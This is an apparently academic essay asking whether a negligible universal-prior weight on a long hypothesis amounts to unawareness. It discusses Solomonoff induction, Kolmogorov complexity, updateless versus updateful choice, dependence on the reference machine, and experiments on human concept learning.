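# Whether a Negligible Prior Weight on Long Hypotheses Amounts to Unawareness

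## Universal priors, updateless choice and unawareness

A universal prior gives a positive probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The probability halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for the hypothesis, so a hypothesis whose shortest program is a thousand bits long starts at about 2^-1000, or roughly one in 10^301. An agent with this prior has, in a formal sense, considered the hypothesis, but it is less clear that the agent would ever act differently from one that had never thought of it. That depends largely on whether the agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in or keeps judging its plans by the probabilities it started with.

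### The universal prior

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability and revises those probabilities in light of evidence. The rules of probability determine how to revise them, but not which hypotheses to include or what priors to give them. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using the set of all computable hypotheses for every problem. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs a sequence of observations or, more generally, a probability for each possible next observation.

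Suppose an observer watches a device print 0s and 1s and has so far seen 01 fifty times. One program that fits these digits prints 01 forever. Another prints 01 fifty times and then only 1s. A third prints 01 fifty times and then a particular list of a thousand digits generated by coin tosses. All three fit the first hundred digits, but they differ in length. The first has to specify only the repeating pattern. The second must also specify the number fifty and the switch to 1s. The third must include the entire list, because random digits have no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

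Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K, puts a number on this. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, defines it for a string x as the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed universal computer U output x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The computer U is the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure K. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates K with two thousand-digit numbers. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" fully describes the first, and a one-line loop will print it. The second is random, so its shortest description is about as long as the number itself, or about 3,300 bits in binary.

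A hypothesis ν then gets the weight 2^-K(ν). Suppose, with made-up figures, that the three programs for the printing device take 20, 30 and 1,030 bits. Their weights are about one in a million, one in a billion and 2^-1030. To predict the next digit the observer adds up the predictions of all the hypotheses, each multiplied by its weight:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^-K(ν) · ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability of the sequence x if ν is true, and the sum runs over every computable hypothesis. If the mixture contained only the two shorter programs, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of endless repetition, and the observer would expect a 0 next with about 99.9 per cent probability. A 1 would rule out endless repetition and leave only the program that switches to 1s.

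Hutter explains that the recipe combines Epicurus's maxim to keep every theory that fits the data with Occam's maxim to prefer the simple ones. The weights never add up to more than 1, because K is defined using only programs written in a code where no program is the beginning of another. The coding theorem also relates each weight to the probability that the reference machine would produce the hypothesis if it were fed random bits as a program.

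A hypothesis is long only relative to a particular machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages, which is short for ordinary languages. But *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concedes that any string, however complex, has a one-bit description on some machine, and that no rigorous definition of a "natural" machine rules this out. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that for any given sequence, the choice of machine can make the difference arbitrarily large. The prior weights are therefore determined only once a machine is fixed.

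### Choosing with and without updating

An updateful agent revises its probabilities on evidence, then picks the act that is best according to the revised probabilities. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose the best policy, a complete plan that specifies what to do after each possible sequence of observations. It then follows this policy whatever it has observed.

The standard case that separates them is counterfactual mugging. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. (*Counterfactual Mugging*, the forum post that set out the puzzle, has a prize of $10,000 and swaps heads and tails.) Before the toss, the two policies compare as follows.

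| Policy | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the coin lands heads, the updateful agent sees this and assigns tails probability zero, so the $1,000 no longer counts in its calculation. It compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. Since the predictor could foresee this refusal, the agent would also have received nothing on tails. Before the toss, the same agent would have signed a binding contract to pay if someone had offered one. The updateless agent pays without a contract because it still judges the policy by the even odds of its prior, which make paying worth $450 in expectation.

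Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability q, the paying policy is worth 500q − 50 dollars and the refusing policy is worth 500(1 − q) dollars, so paying is better whenever q exceeds 55 per cent.

An updateless agent can still respond to what it observes, since its policy can prescribe one act after heads and a different one after tails. But it never changes the weight it gives to each branch, that is, to each course of events that its prior allows. This makes no difference when nothing the agent does in one branch affects its payoff in another, because the best policy then prescribes in each branch what an updateful agent would do there. The two kinds of agent differ under cross-branch dependence, as in the mugging, where the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. There the prior weights determine how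 much a loss in one branch counts against a gain in another. If the coin were biased, the updateless agent would pay only if the probability of tails were above one in eleven.

### Not having thought of something

Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, describes a man deciding whether to go out for Surinamese, Indonesian or Italian food. A cheap and tasty Mexican restaurant right by his home has slipped his mind. He has been there before, and at some point he came to think, without checking, that the pandemic had bankrupted it. Tonight he is unaware of the restaurant, in that he isn't thinking about it at all, even to rule it out as bankrupt.

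A woman who remembers the restaurant and gives it a one per cent chance of having survived the pandemic will eat in the same places as the man on most evenings. Unlike him, she could say what odds she would take on its being open, and she could ring up to check. If a friend mentions having eaten there last week, she raises a probability she already had. The same remark makes the man aware of a possibility he had not been considering. This is awareness growth, and the usual rule for revising probabilities does not determine his starting probability.

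We can't describe the man as giving the Mexican restaurant a probability of zero either. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) quotes the economist Burkhard Schipper, who says that anyone who reports a probability of zero for an event "because I am unaware of it" is talking nonsense, since they must have the event in mind to report on it. A probability of zero could also never rise, because Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Romanovskiy points out that a Bayesian who has divided all her probability among the options she knows has none left for a new one, so she seems forced to give it zero. On this reasoning, a nineteenth-century physicist first hearing of general relativity would have to reject it for good.

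*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models agents who know that their picture of the world may be incomplete. It notes that such an agent can't remedy this by setting aside a little probability beforehand for the models she is leaving out, because she doesn't know which models those are. A universal prior appears to do this for her, since it sets aside a little probability for everything a program can express.

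### Whether a universal prior leaves room for unawareness

There is a short argument that a universal prior leaves no room for unawareness. An agent is unaware of a hypothesis if it is not among the possibilities the agent considers. A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis, so an agent with such a prior is not unaware of any of them. Hutter draws much the same conclusion. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists among the classic puzzles of induction how ordinary Bayesians should add a hypothesis invented after the evidence is in, and what prior they should give it. Hutter argues that with the universal class nothing ever needs to be added, because the class already contains the hypothesis, with a weight that doesn't depend on when somebody thought of it. In Romanovskiy's terms, an agent with a probability for every possible proposition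 has no room for its awareness to grow.

A universal prior is universal only over computable hypotheses and gives uncomputable ones a weight of zero. Hutter regards this as a small loss, because discovering an uncomputable physical system would overturn a widely held thesis about what nature can do. Sterkenburg finds that stance hard to evaluate and counts it as an assumption like any other.

In practice, no real computer could have such a prior. No program can calculate K for every string, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof, after the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method of prediction can succeed on all computable sequences. For any such method, we can construct a sequence by choosing at each step a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the method is, yet the method never learns to predict it. The method would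 have learned to do so if its prior had given that sequence positive weight. So any predictor that runs on a real computer leaves out some computable hypothesis altogether.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, goes further and treats unawareness in general as unfinished computation. A chess player may see every piece on the board and still miss that a tempting capture is a blunder, because she hasn't worked out what follows from a pin. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every consequence, so it never makes this kind of mistake. West's account fits the chess player better than it fits the man who forgot the restaurant, because he lacked an option to reason about, but it does show how much everyday unawareness the ideal agent avoids by definition.

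Even for the ideal agent, the short argument may prove less than it seems to. It shows that the agent's prior includes the hypothesis, but not that including it changes any decision. Suppose one act is better than another by a dollar on every hypothesis except one with a weight of 2^-1000. That hypothesis could reverse the choice only if it put about 10^301 dollars at stake. In all decisions with smaller stakes, the agent chooses exactly as it would without the hypothesis in its prior. One may call this de facto unawareness, where a hypothesis has positive weight but the agent behaves, over some stated class of decisions, as though it had none. The class has to be stated because a hypothesis that makes no difference to everyday choices may matter when the stakes are astronomical.

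An updateful agent need not keep giving the long hypothesis negligible weight. A thousand observations, each twice as probable on the long hypothesis as on its rivals, would offset its thousand-bit penalty in the prior. An updateless agent never makes that revision. Suppose it is in the branch where the long hypothesis is true, has overwhelming evidence of this, and a predictor offers it a trade across branches. According to its prior, it should give up 10^300 dollars in that branch to gain one dollar in a branch whose prior probability is close to 1.

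### Where the question comes from

The question arises where two discussions about updateless agents meet. One concerns agents that lack hypotheses. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that advanced AI systems may come under pressure to make commitments before they have thought of everything relevant. Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and then moves first. A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that she will dare no matter what he does, and she then loses nothing. A crazy opponent always dares, and if she dares too, they crash and she loses 10. If her policy is to swerve whenever the opponent dares, she loses 1 against either type. If p is the probability that the opponent is crazy, her expected loss from always daring is 10p, so she should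 swerve only if p is above one in ten.

Macé and colleagues propose that an Alice who has never conceived of crazy opponents should rewrite her prior when the idea occurs to her, which they call open-minded updatelessness. They leave open how she should set the new prior, though they mention greater weight for simpler hypotheses as one possible principle. With their numbers, an Alice who gives crazy opponents a probability of five per cent is de facto unaware of them, because she dares in every situation in which an unaware Alice would. Under a universal prior, if a crazy opponent took four bits more to describe than a normal one, and there were no other kinds, his probability would be one in seventeen, and Alice would still dare as before.

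The other discussion starts from agents whose priors leave out nothing computable. An updateless agent with a prior as broad as Solomonoff's must consider many bizarre branches, such as the imaginary Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for what they do elsewhere. Because the agent never discards these branches, they can keep influencing its choices long after an updateful agent would have dismissed them. The complaint here is that remote possibilities count for too much, whereas the fear about long hypotheses is that they count for too little. Both concerns arise from judging policies by prior weights that are never updated on evidence.

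No single text appears to state in full the thesis that a negligible weight under a universal prior amounts to unawareness. The thesis comes from reading these discussions together, and whether it holds depends on three questions that neither discussion settles. The first is how small the weights are, given that they vary with the reference machine and that many programs may express the same idea. The second is whether a weight that small can still matter to a decision, either for an agent that updates or for one that doesn't. The third is whether a few hundred bits can encode everything that an agent could need to think of.

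## How small the weight of a long hypothesis is

Long hypotheses have small weights partly for a reason unrelated to description length. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most ten hypotheses can have a weight of a tenth or more, and at most a thousand can have a weight of a thousandth or more. There are infinitely many computable hypotheses, so all but finitely many must fall below any given positive threshold. This holds even for a prior designed to favour long hypotheses. Its weights can rise over the first trillion hypotheses in the list, but they must eventually fall towards zero.

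A universal prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit of description length. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a program and had weight 2^-n, the weights at each length would add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that Solomonoff's original measure had this fault. This is why K counts only programs in a code where none is the beginning of another. Such a program must encode where it ends, which takes some extra bits. For a text of n bits, about 2 log₂ n extra bits are enough, or 22 for a text of 1,800 bits.

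### A scale for the weights

Suppose someone can state a hypothesis completely in 300 words of English, or about 1,800 characters with spaces. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how much information each character carries by having people guess the next character of a text from the ones before it. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), he took his results to suggest that the amount levels off once the guesser has seen about 100 characters. He estimated it at roughly one bit per character. At that rate, the description takes 1,800 bits and the hypothesis has a weight of 2^-1800, or about 10^-542.

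The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The chance of picking one particular atom at random equals the weight of a 266-bit hypothesis, which is about 44 words long. The weight of the 300-word hypothesis is smaller than the chance of picking that atom six times in a row.

The exponent depends heavily on how one converts words into bits.

| Assumption about the 300 words | Bits | Weight |
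|---|---|---|
| Eight bits per character, as in an ordinary text file | 14,400 | 10^-4335 |
| One bit per character | 1,800 | 10^-542 |
| One bit per character, with a third of the bits going on the choice of wording | 1,200 | 10^-361 |

The last row allows for a point in *Information rate of meaningful communication* (2025), that people who use language to communicate care about the meaning and mostly ignore the exact phrasing. If 2^600 different wordings would convey the same hypothesis, then 600 of the 1,800 bits do nothing except select one of them. (The 600 is made up.)

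A larger assumption is that the reference machine has a model of English built in. Shannon's guessers could predict the next letter because they had been reading English for years. A bare machine has no such knowledge, so the program would have to contain a model of English and some means of turning an English description into numerical predictions, which could add far more than 1,800 bits. Every hypothesis in the same form would be longer by the same number of bits, though, so the odds between any two of them would not change. A hypothesis that takes 300 words to explain might also have a much shorter program that doesn't use English, just as a one-line formula can define a curve that would take a page of prose to describe.

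The description length of a hypothesis depends on how much arbitrary detail it contains, not on how large or strange it is. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, gives an example in his 1971 dissertation, available in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010). After n zeros in a row, a universal prior still assigns a probability above 1/(C · n · log² n) to the next digit being 1, for some constant C. For a million zeros, ignoring the constant, this is about one in 400 million, far above 2^-1000000, the chance of a million zeros from a fair coin. A break after exactly a million zeros has a short description because the number one million does.

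### Whether many programs can add up to a large weight

These estimates count only the shortest program for a hypothesis. Infinitely many longer programs express the same hypothesis, since one can always add instructions that do nothing, and their combined weight might be far greater than that of the shortest. In a 1960 report, Solomonoff assigned probability 2^-N to a sequence whose shortest description has N digits. But *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts that he also thought that if a sequence can be described in several ways, each description should get some weight.

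For finite strings, Levin settled the matter. Let m(x) be the total weight of all the programs that print x and then stop:

m(x) = Σ 2^-length(p), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x

Levin's coding theorem gives a bound on both sides, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) writes with two constants that are the same for every x:

c₁ · 2^-K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ c₂ · 2^-K(x)

The left half is easy, because the shortest program is one of the programs in the sum. The right half is more surprising, because it means that many long programs can't give a string a large weight unless the string also has a short program. For example, if 2^900 different programs of 1,000 bits each print x, their total weight is 2^-100, so by the theorem x also has a program of about 100 bits.

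*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves this by turning it into a storage problem. A procedure runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total, for each string, of the weight of the programs that have printed it so far. The numbers between 0 and 1 serve as storage space. Each time the total for x passes 2^-k for some whole number k, the procedure reserves a new segment of length 2^-(k+1) for x. With sensible placement the space never runs out, because the segments for x add up to no more than m(x), and the totals for all strings add up to no more than 1. A segment of length 2^-j has an address of j bits. Given the address, a fixed program can repeat the procedure and look up which string the segment belongs to. A string with a large total therefore gets a short address, which serves as a short program for it.

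Keeping the running totals requires recognising when two programs have produced the same thing. That is easy if both print a string and stop. But a hypothesis about the world makes predictions for every possible sequence of observations, and no algorithm can determine in general whether two programs agree on all of them. For this reason, Leon Lang thinks the coding theorem probably fails if hypotheses count as the same when they make the same predictions (*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*). Lang was responding in part to Nate Soares, who argues in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* that having very many codes is another way for a function to be simple. Soares's example is gauge symmetry in physics, where many mathematical descriptions correspond to one physical situation. Several commenters had replied to Soares that counting all the codes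 could make a difference of at most a constant number of bits.

Even if Lang is right, the difference is limited. In *Enumerating Complexity Revisited*, Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov (2023) study programs that run forever, listing the members of a set. A program can express a predictive hypothesis this way by listing every pair of a sequence x and a fraction q such that the hypothesis gives x a probability above q. Two programs make the same predictions exactly when they list the same pairs. The paper's theorem is that if a random program lists a given set with probability 2^-k, then some program of about 2k bits also lists it, give or take a term that grows like log k. (Robert Solovay had earlier proved this with 3k.) A hypothesis whose shortest program takes 1,800 bits therefore has a total weight of at most about 2^-900, or 10^-271, no matter how many longer programs it has.

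Nobody knows whether the 2 can be lowered to 1, which would make the result nearly as strong as the one for finite strings. Shekhovtsov and colleagues connect this question to a game in which Bob moves a swarm of ants and Alice moves cats. The places on the board are finite sets, and both players may move only from a set to a larger one. Alice must keep a cat at every place that holds at least a fraction ε of the ants. The ants stand for random programs and the cats for short ones, so the number of cats she needs determines how long the short programs have to be. She can win with a number of cats proportional to 1/ε². She needs more than 1/ε, since Bob beats four cats when ε is 1/4. Nobody knows where between these bounds the smallest sufficient number lies.

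The exact weight of a single hypothesis matters less for an agent that judges its policies by expected value, because such an agent uses only the mixture of all the hypotheses. Lang notes that the mixture is the same, up to a constant factor, whether one counts only the shortest program for each hypothesis or all of them. The weight of a single hypothesis also depends partly on how one divides the mixture into hypotheses. In a reply to a commenter, Lang gives an example in which the hypothesis ν is an even blend of ν₀ and ν₁. A prior that gives a third to each of the three hypotheses makes the same forecasts as a prior that gives a half to ν₀, a half to ν₁ and nothing to ν.

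This complicates the test for de facto unawareness, which is whether deleting a hypothesis from the prior would change the agent's choices. Deleting it may change very little, because near copies remain. For example, a program that makes the same predictions for a billion years and different ones afterward needs only a few dozen more bits than the original, to state the date. The test is meaningful only if one also deletes every hypothesis that makes the same predictions over the period relevant to the decision.

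Over a limited period, it is natural to weigh a definite course of observations, such as the first n digits of an endless sequence. Levin conjectured that a coding theorem would hold here too. As *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports, Péter Gács disproved this, but the discrepancy is at most about the number of bits needed to write down the exponent, plus a constant. For an exponent near 1,800, that is roughly a dozen bits, so counting every program might raise a weight of 10^-542 to something like 10^-538.

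### What a change of machine can do

All these lengths are lengths on a particular reference machine. The rule that a change of machine shifts K by at most a constant is called the invariance theorem. For two universal machines U and V it reads

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c, roughly the length of a translator, is the same for every x. Weights on the two machines therefore differ by a factor of at most 2^c. If c were 500 bits, a hypothesis of 1,800 bits on one machine would take between 1,300 and 2,300 bits on the other, and its weight would lie between about 10^-692 and 10^-391.

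No single c covers all pairs of machines, so the theorem is compatible with the earlier point that anything can have a one-bit description on some machine. Suppose a hypothesis H needs 1,800 bits on an ordinary machine. We can build a new machine that starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, it runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the program, and if the bit is 1, it produces H. Every other hypothesis needs at most one more bit than before, while H gets a one-bit program and a weight of at least a half. The resulting prior is still universal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that any computable environment can be mixed into a universal prior at almost any weight, and one of its constructions gives a single environment a weight of 99.9 per cent.

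The invariance theorem still holds for these two machines, but c is now about 1,800 bits because a program that makes the ordinary machine simulate the new one has to contain H. The theorem therefore allows a discrepancy as large as the description length of H, so it does not imply that H has a small weight on every machine.

To exclude the rigged machine, one would have to require both that an acceptable machine can imitate an ordinary one with a short program and that the ordinary machine can imitate the candidate with a short program. The first requirement alone would not exclude it, since the rigged machine can imitate an ordinary one with a single bit. Leike and Hutter consider both requirements and object that they only shift the choice to which machine to call ordinary. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid choosing a starting machine. He considered a process that jumps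 between universal machines, with jumps more likely where the translator is shorter, and looked for the long-run share of time it would spend on each machine. Those shares could have measured how natural a machine is, but he proved that no such stable distribution exists.

The choice of machine can also determine what an agent does. Leike and Hutter take AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises its expected reward under a universal prior, and pick any computable policy, even a silly one. They then shift most of the prior weight to a particular world. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this world behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect, but once AIXI departs from it, the world gives no further reward. While AIXI complies, no observation can count against this world, because its predictions match those of the original mixture. So AIXI keeps to the policy as long as its expected reward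 from doing so stays above a small threshold.

Whether a hypothesis has negligible weight therefore depends on which universal machine is in use. Sterkenburg treats choosing a universal machine as equivalent to choosing a computable set of prior weights for the mixture. On that view, it makes little sense to treat the machine as a technical detail and the resulting weights as a discovery about the hypotheses.

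Even so, no choice of machine can give every hypothesis a large weight. On any given machine, at most 2^100 hypotheses can have a weight of 2^-100 or more, and infinitely many must have less. The choice of machine affects which hypotheses fall in each group. A designer who worries that an agent will neglect H can give H a short code, but only after thinking of H, and most of the hypotheses that nobody has thought of will keep their small weights.

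### Fully specified worlds and coarse claims

The 1,030-bit program for the printing device contains a list of a thousand random digits, and its weight is 2^-1030. Under another hypothesis, the device prints 01 fifty times and then tosses a fair coin for each further digit. This hypothesis needs no list, and if it takes 40 bits, its weight is about one in a trillion. Someone who talks loosely of "the possibility that the device goes random" might mean either hypothesis, since both describe a device that prints 01 for a while and then a jumble.

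The same arithmetic applies to any string. The hypothesis λ that every digit is a fair coin toss gives each string of n digits the probability 2^-n. The universal mixture ξ is a sum of positive terms, and λ supplies one of them, so for every string x of n digits

ξ(x) ≥ 2^-K(λ) · 2^-n

If λ takes 20 bits, each string of a thousand digits has a probability of at least 2^-1020. The shares of all 2^1000 such strings under λ add up to 2^-20, or about one in a million, which is the weight of the coarse claim that the digits are coin tosses. Nearly every string has a minute probability, even though the claim that covers them all does not.

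One can separate the two costs by describing a string in two steps, first naming a set that contains it and then giving its position in the set. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) writes this as

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log |S| + O(1)

where |S| is the number of members of S and O(1) stands for a constant. If S is the set of all strings of a thousand digits, it takes few bits to name but leaves a thousand bits to pay for the position. S then captures only one property of x, namely its length. At the other extreme, S contains x alone and captures every property that x has, but naming it takes as many bits as naming x. Somebody who makes a coarse claim pays for the set and leaves the position open.

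When a great many long hypotheses share a feature but each has little weight, they almost never add up to give much weight to the claim that the feature is present. In *Sets Have Simple Members* (2011), Epstein and Levin show that the combined weight of a finite set of strings is close to the weight of its simplest member, unless the set contains a lot of information about the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. No algorithm can answer that question in general, and Epstein and Levin argue that there is no way to generate a set containing that much information about it.

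There are 2^100 strings that begin with one particular list of 900 random binary digits and continue with any 100 more. Most of them need a program of about 1,000 bits, but the simplest, which ends in 100 zeros, needs only about 900. Its weight is therefore about 2^-900, which is also roughly the combined weight of the whole set. The set of all thousand-digit strings that have no short program is an exception. Its combined weight is large even though each string has little weight, but identifying its members requires knowing which shorter programs halt.

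As a rule, then, a claim is about as heavy as the simplest way for it to be true. Small changes in wording can change its weight enormously. The claim that the device will begin by printing a particular list of a thousand random digits has a weight of around 2^-1000. The claim that the list will appear somewhere in the first million digits is at most about a million times heavier, or roughly 2^-980. But the claim that the list will appear sooner or later is at least as heavy as the coin-tossing hypothesis, because a coin tossed forever will produce every finite list with probability 1. A short program that prints all the binary numbers in order will also produce it.

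Many ideas that take a long time to explain are in the same position. A 300-word portrait of a reckless driver has a weight of about 10^-542 on the earlier estimate. But if an agent in a game of Chicken needs to know only that some drivers never swerve, ten words may cover everything relevant to its decision. Ten words take about 60 bits, which gives a weight of about 10^-18. The agent can leave the other details of the portrait open, so that its hypothesis includes all the other drivers who would behave the same way.

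In other decisions the agent needs the detail itself. Suppose anyone who recites a certain password of a thousand random binary digits receives a fortune. The claim that such a password exists is short, so an agent with a universal prior gives it a respectable weight. But the claim that a particular string is the password gets a weight of around 2^-1000. The agent can take the existence of the password seriously and still have no reason to recite one string rather than another.

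## Whether there are concepts with no short encoding

The password takes a thousand bits because nothing shorter would reproduce it. Concepts might be different, since a mind has to be able to grasp them. To test this, we can treat a concept as a rule that sorts cases into those that fall under it and those that don't. The concept of a prime number sorts whole numbers, and the concept of a chair sorts pieces of furniture. An encoding of a concept is then a program that takes any case and outputs yes or no.

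### How many sortings have short programs

There are 2^100 ways to label each of 100 distinct objects "yes" or "no", but only 2^81 − 1 strings of 80 bits or fewer. Even if each of those strings were a program for a different labelling, fewer than one labelling in 500,000 would have a program that short.

The proportion is far smaller for larger collections. A lecture at the University of Edinburgh (2025) applies the same count to computer files of one megabyte, or eight million bits. At most one such file in 2^800 has a description at least 0.01 per cent shorter than the file. By comparison, if two people each picked a proton at random from the observable universe, the chance that they picked the same one would be roughly one in 2^272.

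Every way of sorting a finite collection into two groups has a program, because a program can list the answers. For 100 objects, this takes little more than 100 bits. But a program can't list the answers for every whole number. There are more ways to sort the whole numbers than there are programs, so nearly all of those ways have no program of any length. The University of Edinburgh lecturer adds that almost all the functions we care about are still computable.

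Tossing a coin for each object produces a sorting that almost certainly has no short program. But nobody can prove that a particular sorting has none, once the sorting is long enough, and *Algorithmic information theory* explains why. Suppose a sound set of axioms that fills f bits proves that some string of n bits, with n much larger than f, has no program much shorter than itself. A computer could then go through all the proofs in order and print the first string of that length for which it found such a proof. The instructions for this search take only about f + log n bits, so they would be a short program for that string, which contradicts the proof.

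### Whether an arbitrary sorting is a concept

A list of coin tosses may not count as a concept. Requiring concepts to be simple would exclude such lists, but in 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Let "grue" mean green before 1 January 2030 and blue from then on, and let "bleen" mean the reverse. "All emeralds are grue" sounds strange to an English speaker, who needs a date to explain it. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find it plain, but would need a date to explain "all emeralds are green", which means that emeralds are grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* includes this riddle among its puzzles of induction because the new words make the strange hypothesis shorter than the plausible one.

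Grue, however, has a short encoding. In either vocabulary, the colour without its own word takes a few dozen extra bits to define, enough to specify the date and the switch. Scott Aaronson, who retells the riddle in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), imagines a programming language with no built-in multiplication, only the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer could still multiply, because F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y equals 2xy. Changing the basic vocabulary can make a concept's short encoding somewhat longer, but a vocabulary that gives a random list of a million answers a short encoding must have something close to the list built into it.

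The philosopher David Lewis denied that all vocabularies are equally good. In work from 1983 onwards, he held that every class of things corresponds to a property, including classes that no language could single out. But he thought that a few properties, probably including mass and charge, are perfectly natural and account for the real similarities between things. The longer the definition another property needs in terms of these, the less natural it is. This amounts to choosing a privileged reference machine whose basic instructions are the perfectly natural properties. On such a machine, green may have a shorter encoding than grue, whatever words people use. But nearly all properties, in Lewis's broad sense, would still have no short encoding.

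Another reply to Goodman tries to make the choice of vocabulary unimportant without Lewis's metaphysics. Defenders of Solomonoff's theory often say that predictions based on different machines converge with enough data. They also usually answer the worry about uncomputability by proposing computable approximations. Sven Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that they can't combine the two answers, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal. Convergence wouldn't help an updateless agent anyway, because such an agent keeps using its initial weights.

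dxu, a forum commenter, suggests instead that physics narrows the choice. No physical system could implement some encoding schemes, and virtually all the rest would agree on which optimisation criteria are natural. It's doubtful that this excludes enough. A machine with grue built in would be as easy to make as one with green, and the rigged machine that gives a 1,800-bit hypothesis a one-bit code needs only a little extra memory.

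Another way to investigate which sortings count as concepts is to test which ones people can learn. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman reported on 215 subjects who learned to recognise invented species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in up to four yes-or-no features, based on the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. Subjects saw all the members of a species displayed above all the non-members for 10 to 20 seconds. They then saw every amoeba again in random order and pressed a button to say whether it belonged to the species.

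Feldman measured the Boolean complexity of each species, the number of features mentioned in the shortest formula for it that uses only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and shaded, or large and unshaded" can be shortened to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4. Feldman tested 41 types of species in six families, and people made more mistakes as the formulas got longer. They also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together the two effects explained about half the variation in performance. Within single families, complexity explained 37 to 98 per cent of it.

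Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had already studied one of the families in 1961. They compared six ways of splitting eight objects with three features into two groups of four, and nobody had found a simple explanation for the order of difficulty. Feldman noticed that the shortest formulas for the six have lengths 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order exactly. In the hardest type, an object belongs if it has an even number of the three features. A language with a basic term for "an even number of" could define this type by mentioning each feature only once. People's difficulty with it is therefore some evidence about the basic vocabulary of human thought, which Goodman's riddle does not settle.

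Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, takes Boolean complexity to measure how natural a concept is, but asks how far the result extends to other kinds of concept. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, extend it to two-dimensional categories, some regular and some highly irregular, and find that description length again accounts well for people's performance. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe the amoeba experiments as the high point of a research programme that ranked concepts by the form of their definitions.

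These experiments compare concepts that differ very little in length. Four yes-or-no features give 16 possible amoebas, so a list of 16 answers is enough to define any species in the study. People struggle with some of these species when they have 20 seconds to look, but they may still be able to learn longer concepts. A postman who has walked the same round for years may know which of its 100 houses have a dog. If about half of them do, in no particular pattern, he has memorised and uses every day an arbitrary sorting of the kind that takes about 100 bits to encode.

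### Encoding a concept by way of its thinker

The postman learned his list by walking the round, and what is on it depends on where the dogs are. This suggests an argument that every concept anyone can form has a fairly short encoding, however arbitrary it looks. Thinking is a computable process that turns evidence into concepts, and the evidence comes from a world whose laws have a short description. So instead of spelling out the concept, a program could simulate the world from its laws, find the thinker and read off how the thinker would sort each case.

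The argument starts from a general bound on computation, which Pieter Adriaans gives in *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019):

K(output) ≤ K(input) + K(program) + O(1)

This is hard to dispute, because the program and its input together already describe the output. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* reports a related result by Levin, that no deterministic algorithm can increase the information one string contains about another by more than a constant. The result limits what thinking can achieve, so somebody who has never come across the thousand-digit password can't work it out by reflection.

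By itself the bound promises little, because the evidence may be very long. If a person took in ten million bits a second (a made-up figure) for sixty years, the evidence would come to about 2 × 10^16 bits. The encoding is short only if the evidence has a short description too, and for that the argument relies on the laws of nature:

K(concept) ≤ K(laws) + K(address) + O(1)

The address specifies where and when to find the thinker in the simulated world. The constant covers the instructions for presenting a case to the simulated thinker and recording the answer.

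Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates that the standard model of particle physics together with gravity would fill about three pages of logic, including the twenty or so constants and the required mathematics. A program to simulate the universe from these laws might take ten pages, which is about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits. He conjectures that the shortest program could be a tenth as long.

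Hutter admits that the combined theory is probably inconsistent as it stands, and that it isn't immediately clear how to turn it into a simulation. He also assumes outright that the world is computable. The continuous quantities in physics are less of an obstacle than they might seem, because observations have limited precision. For well-behaved theories, each constant takes about ½ log₂ n bits to encode given n observations, or about 20 bits given a trillion.

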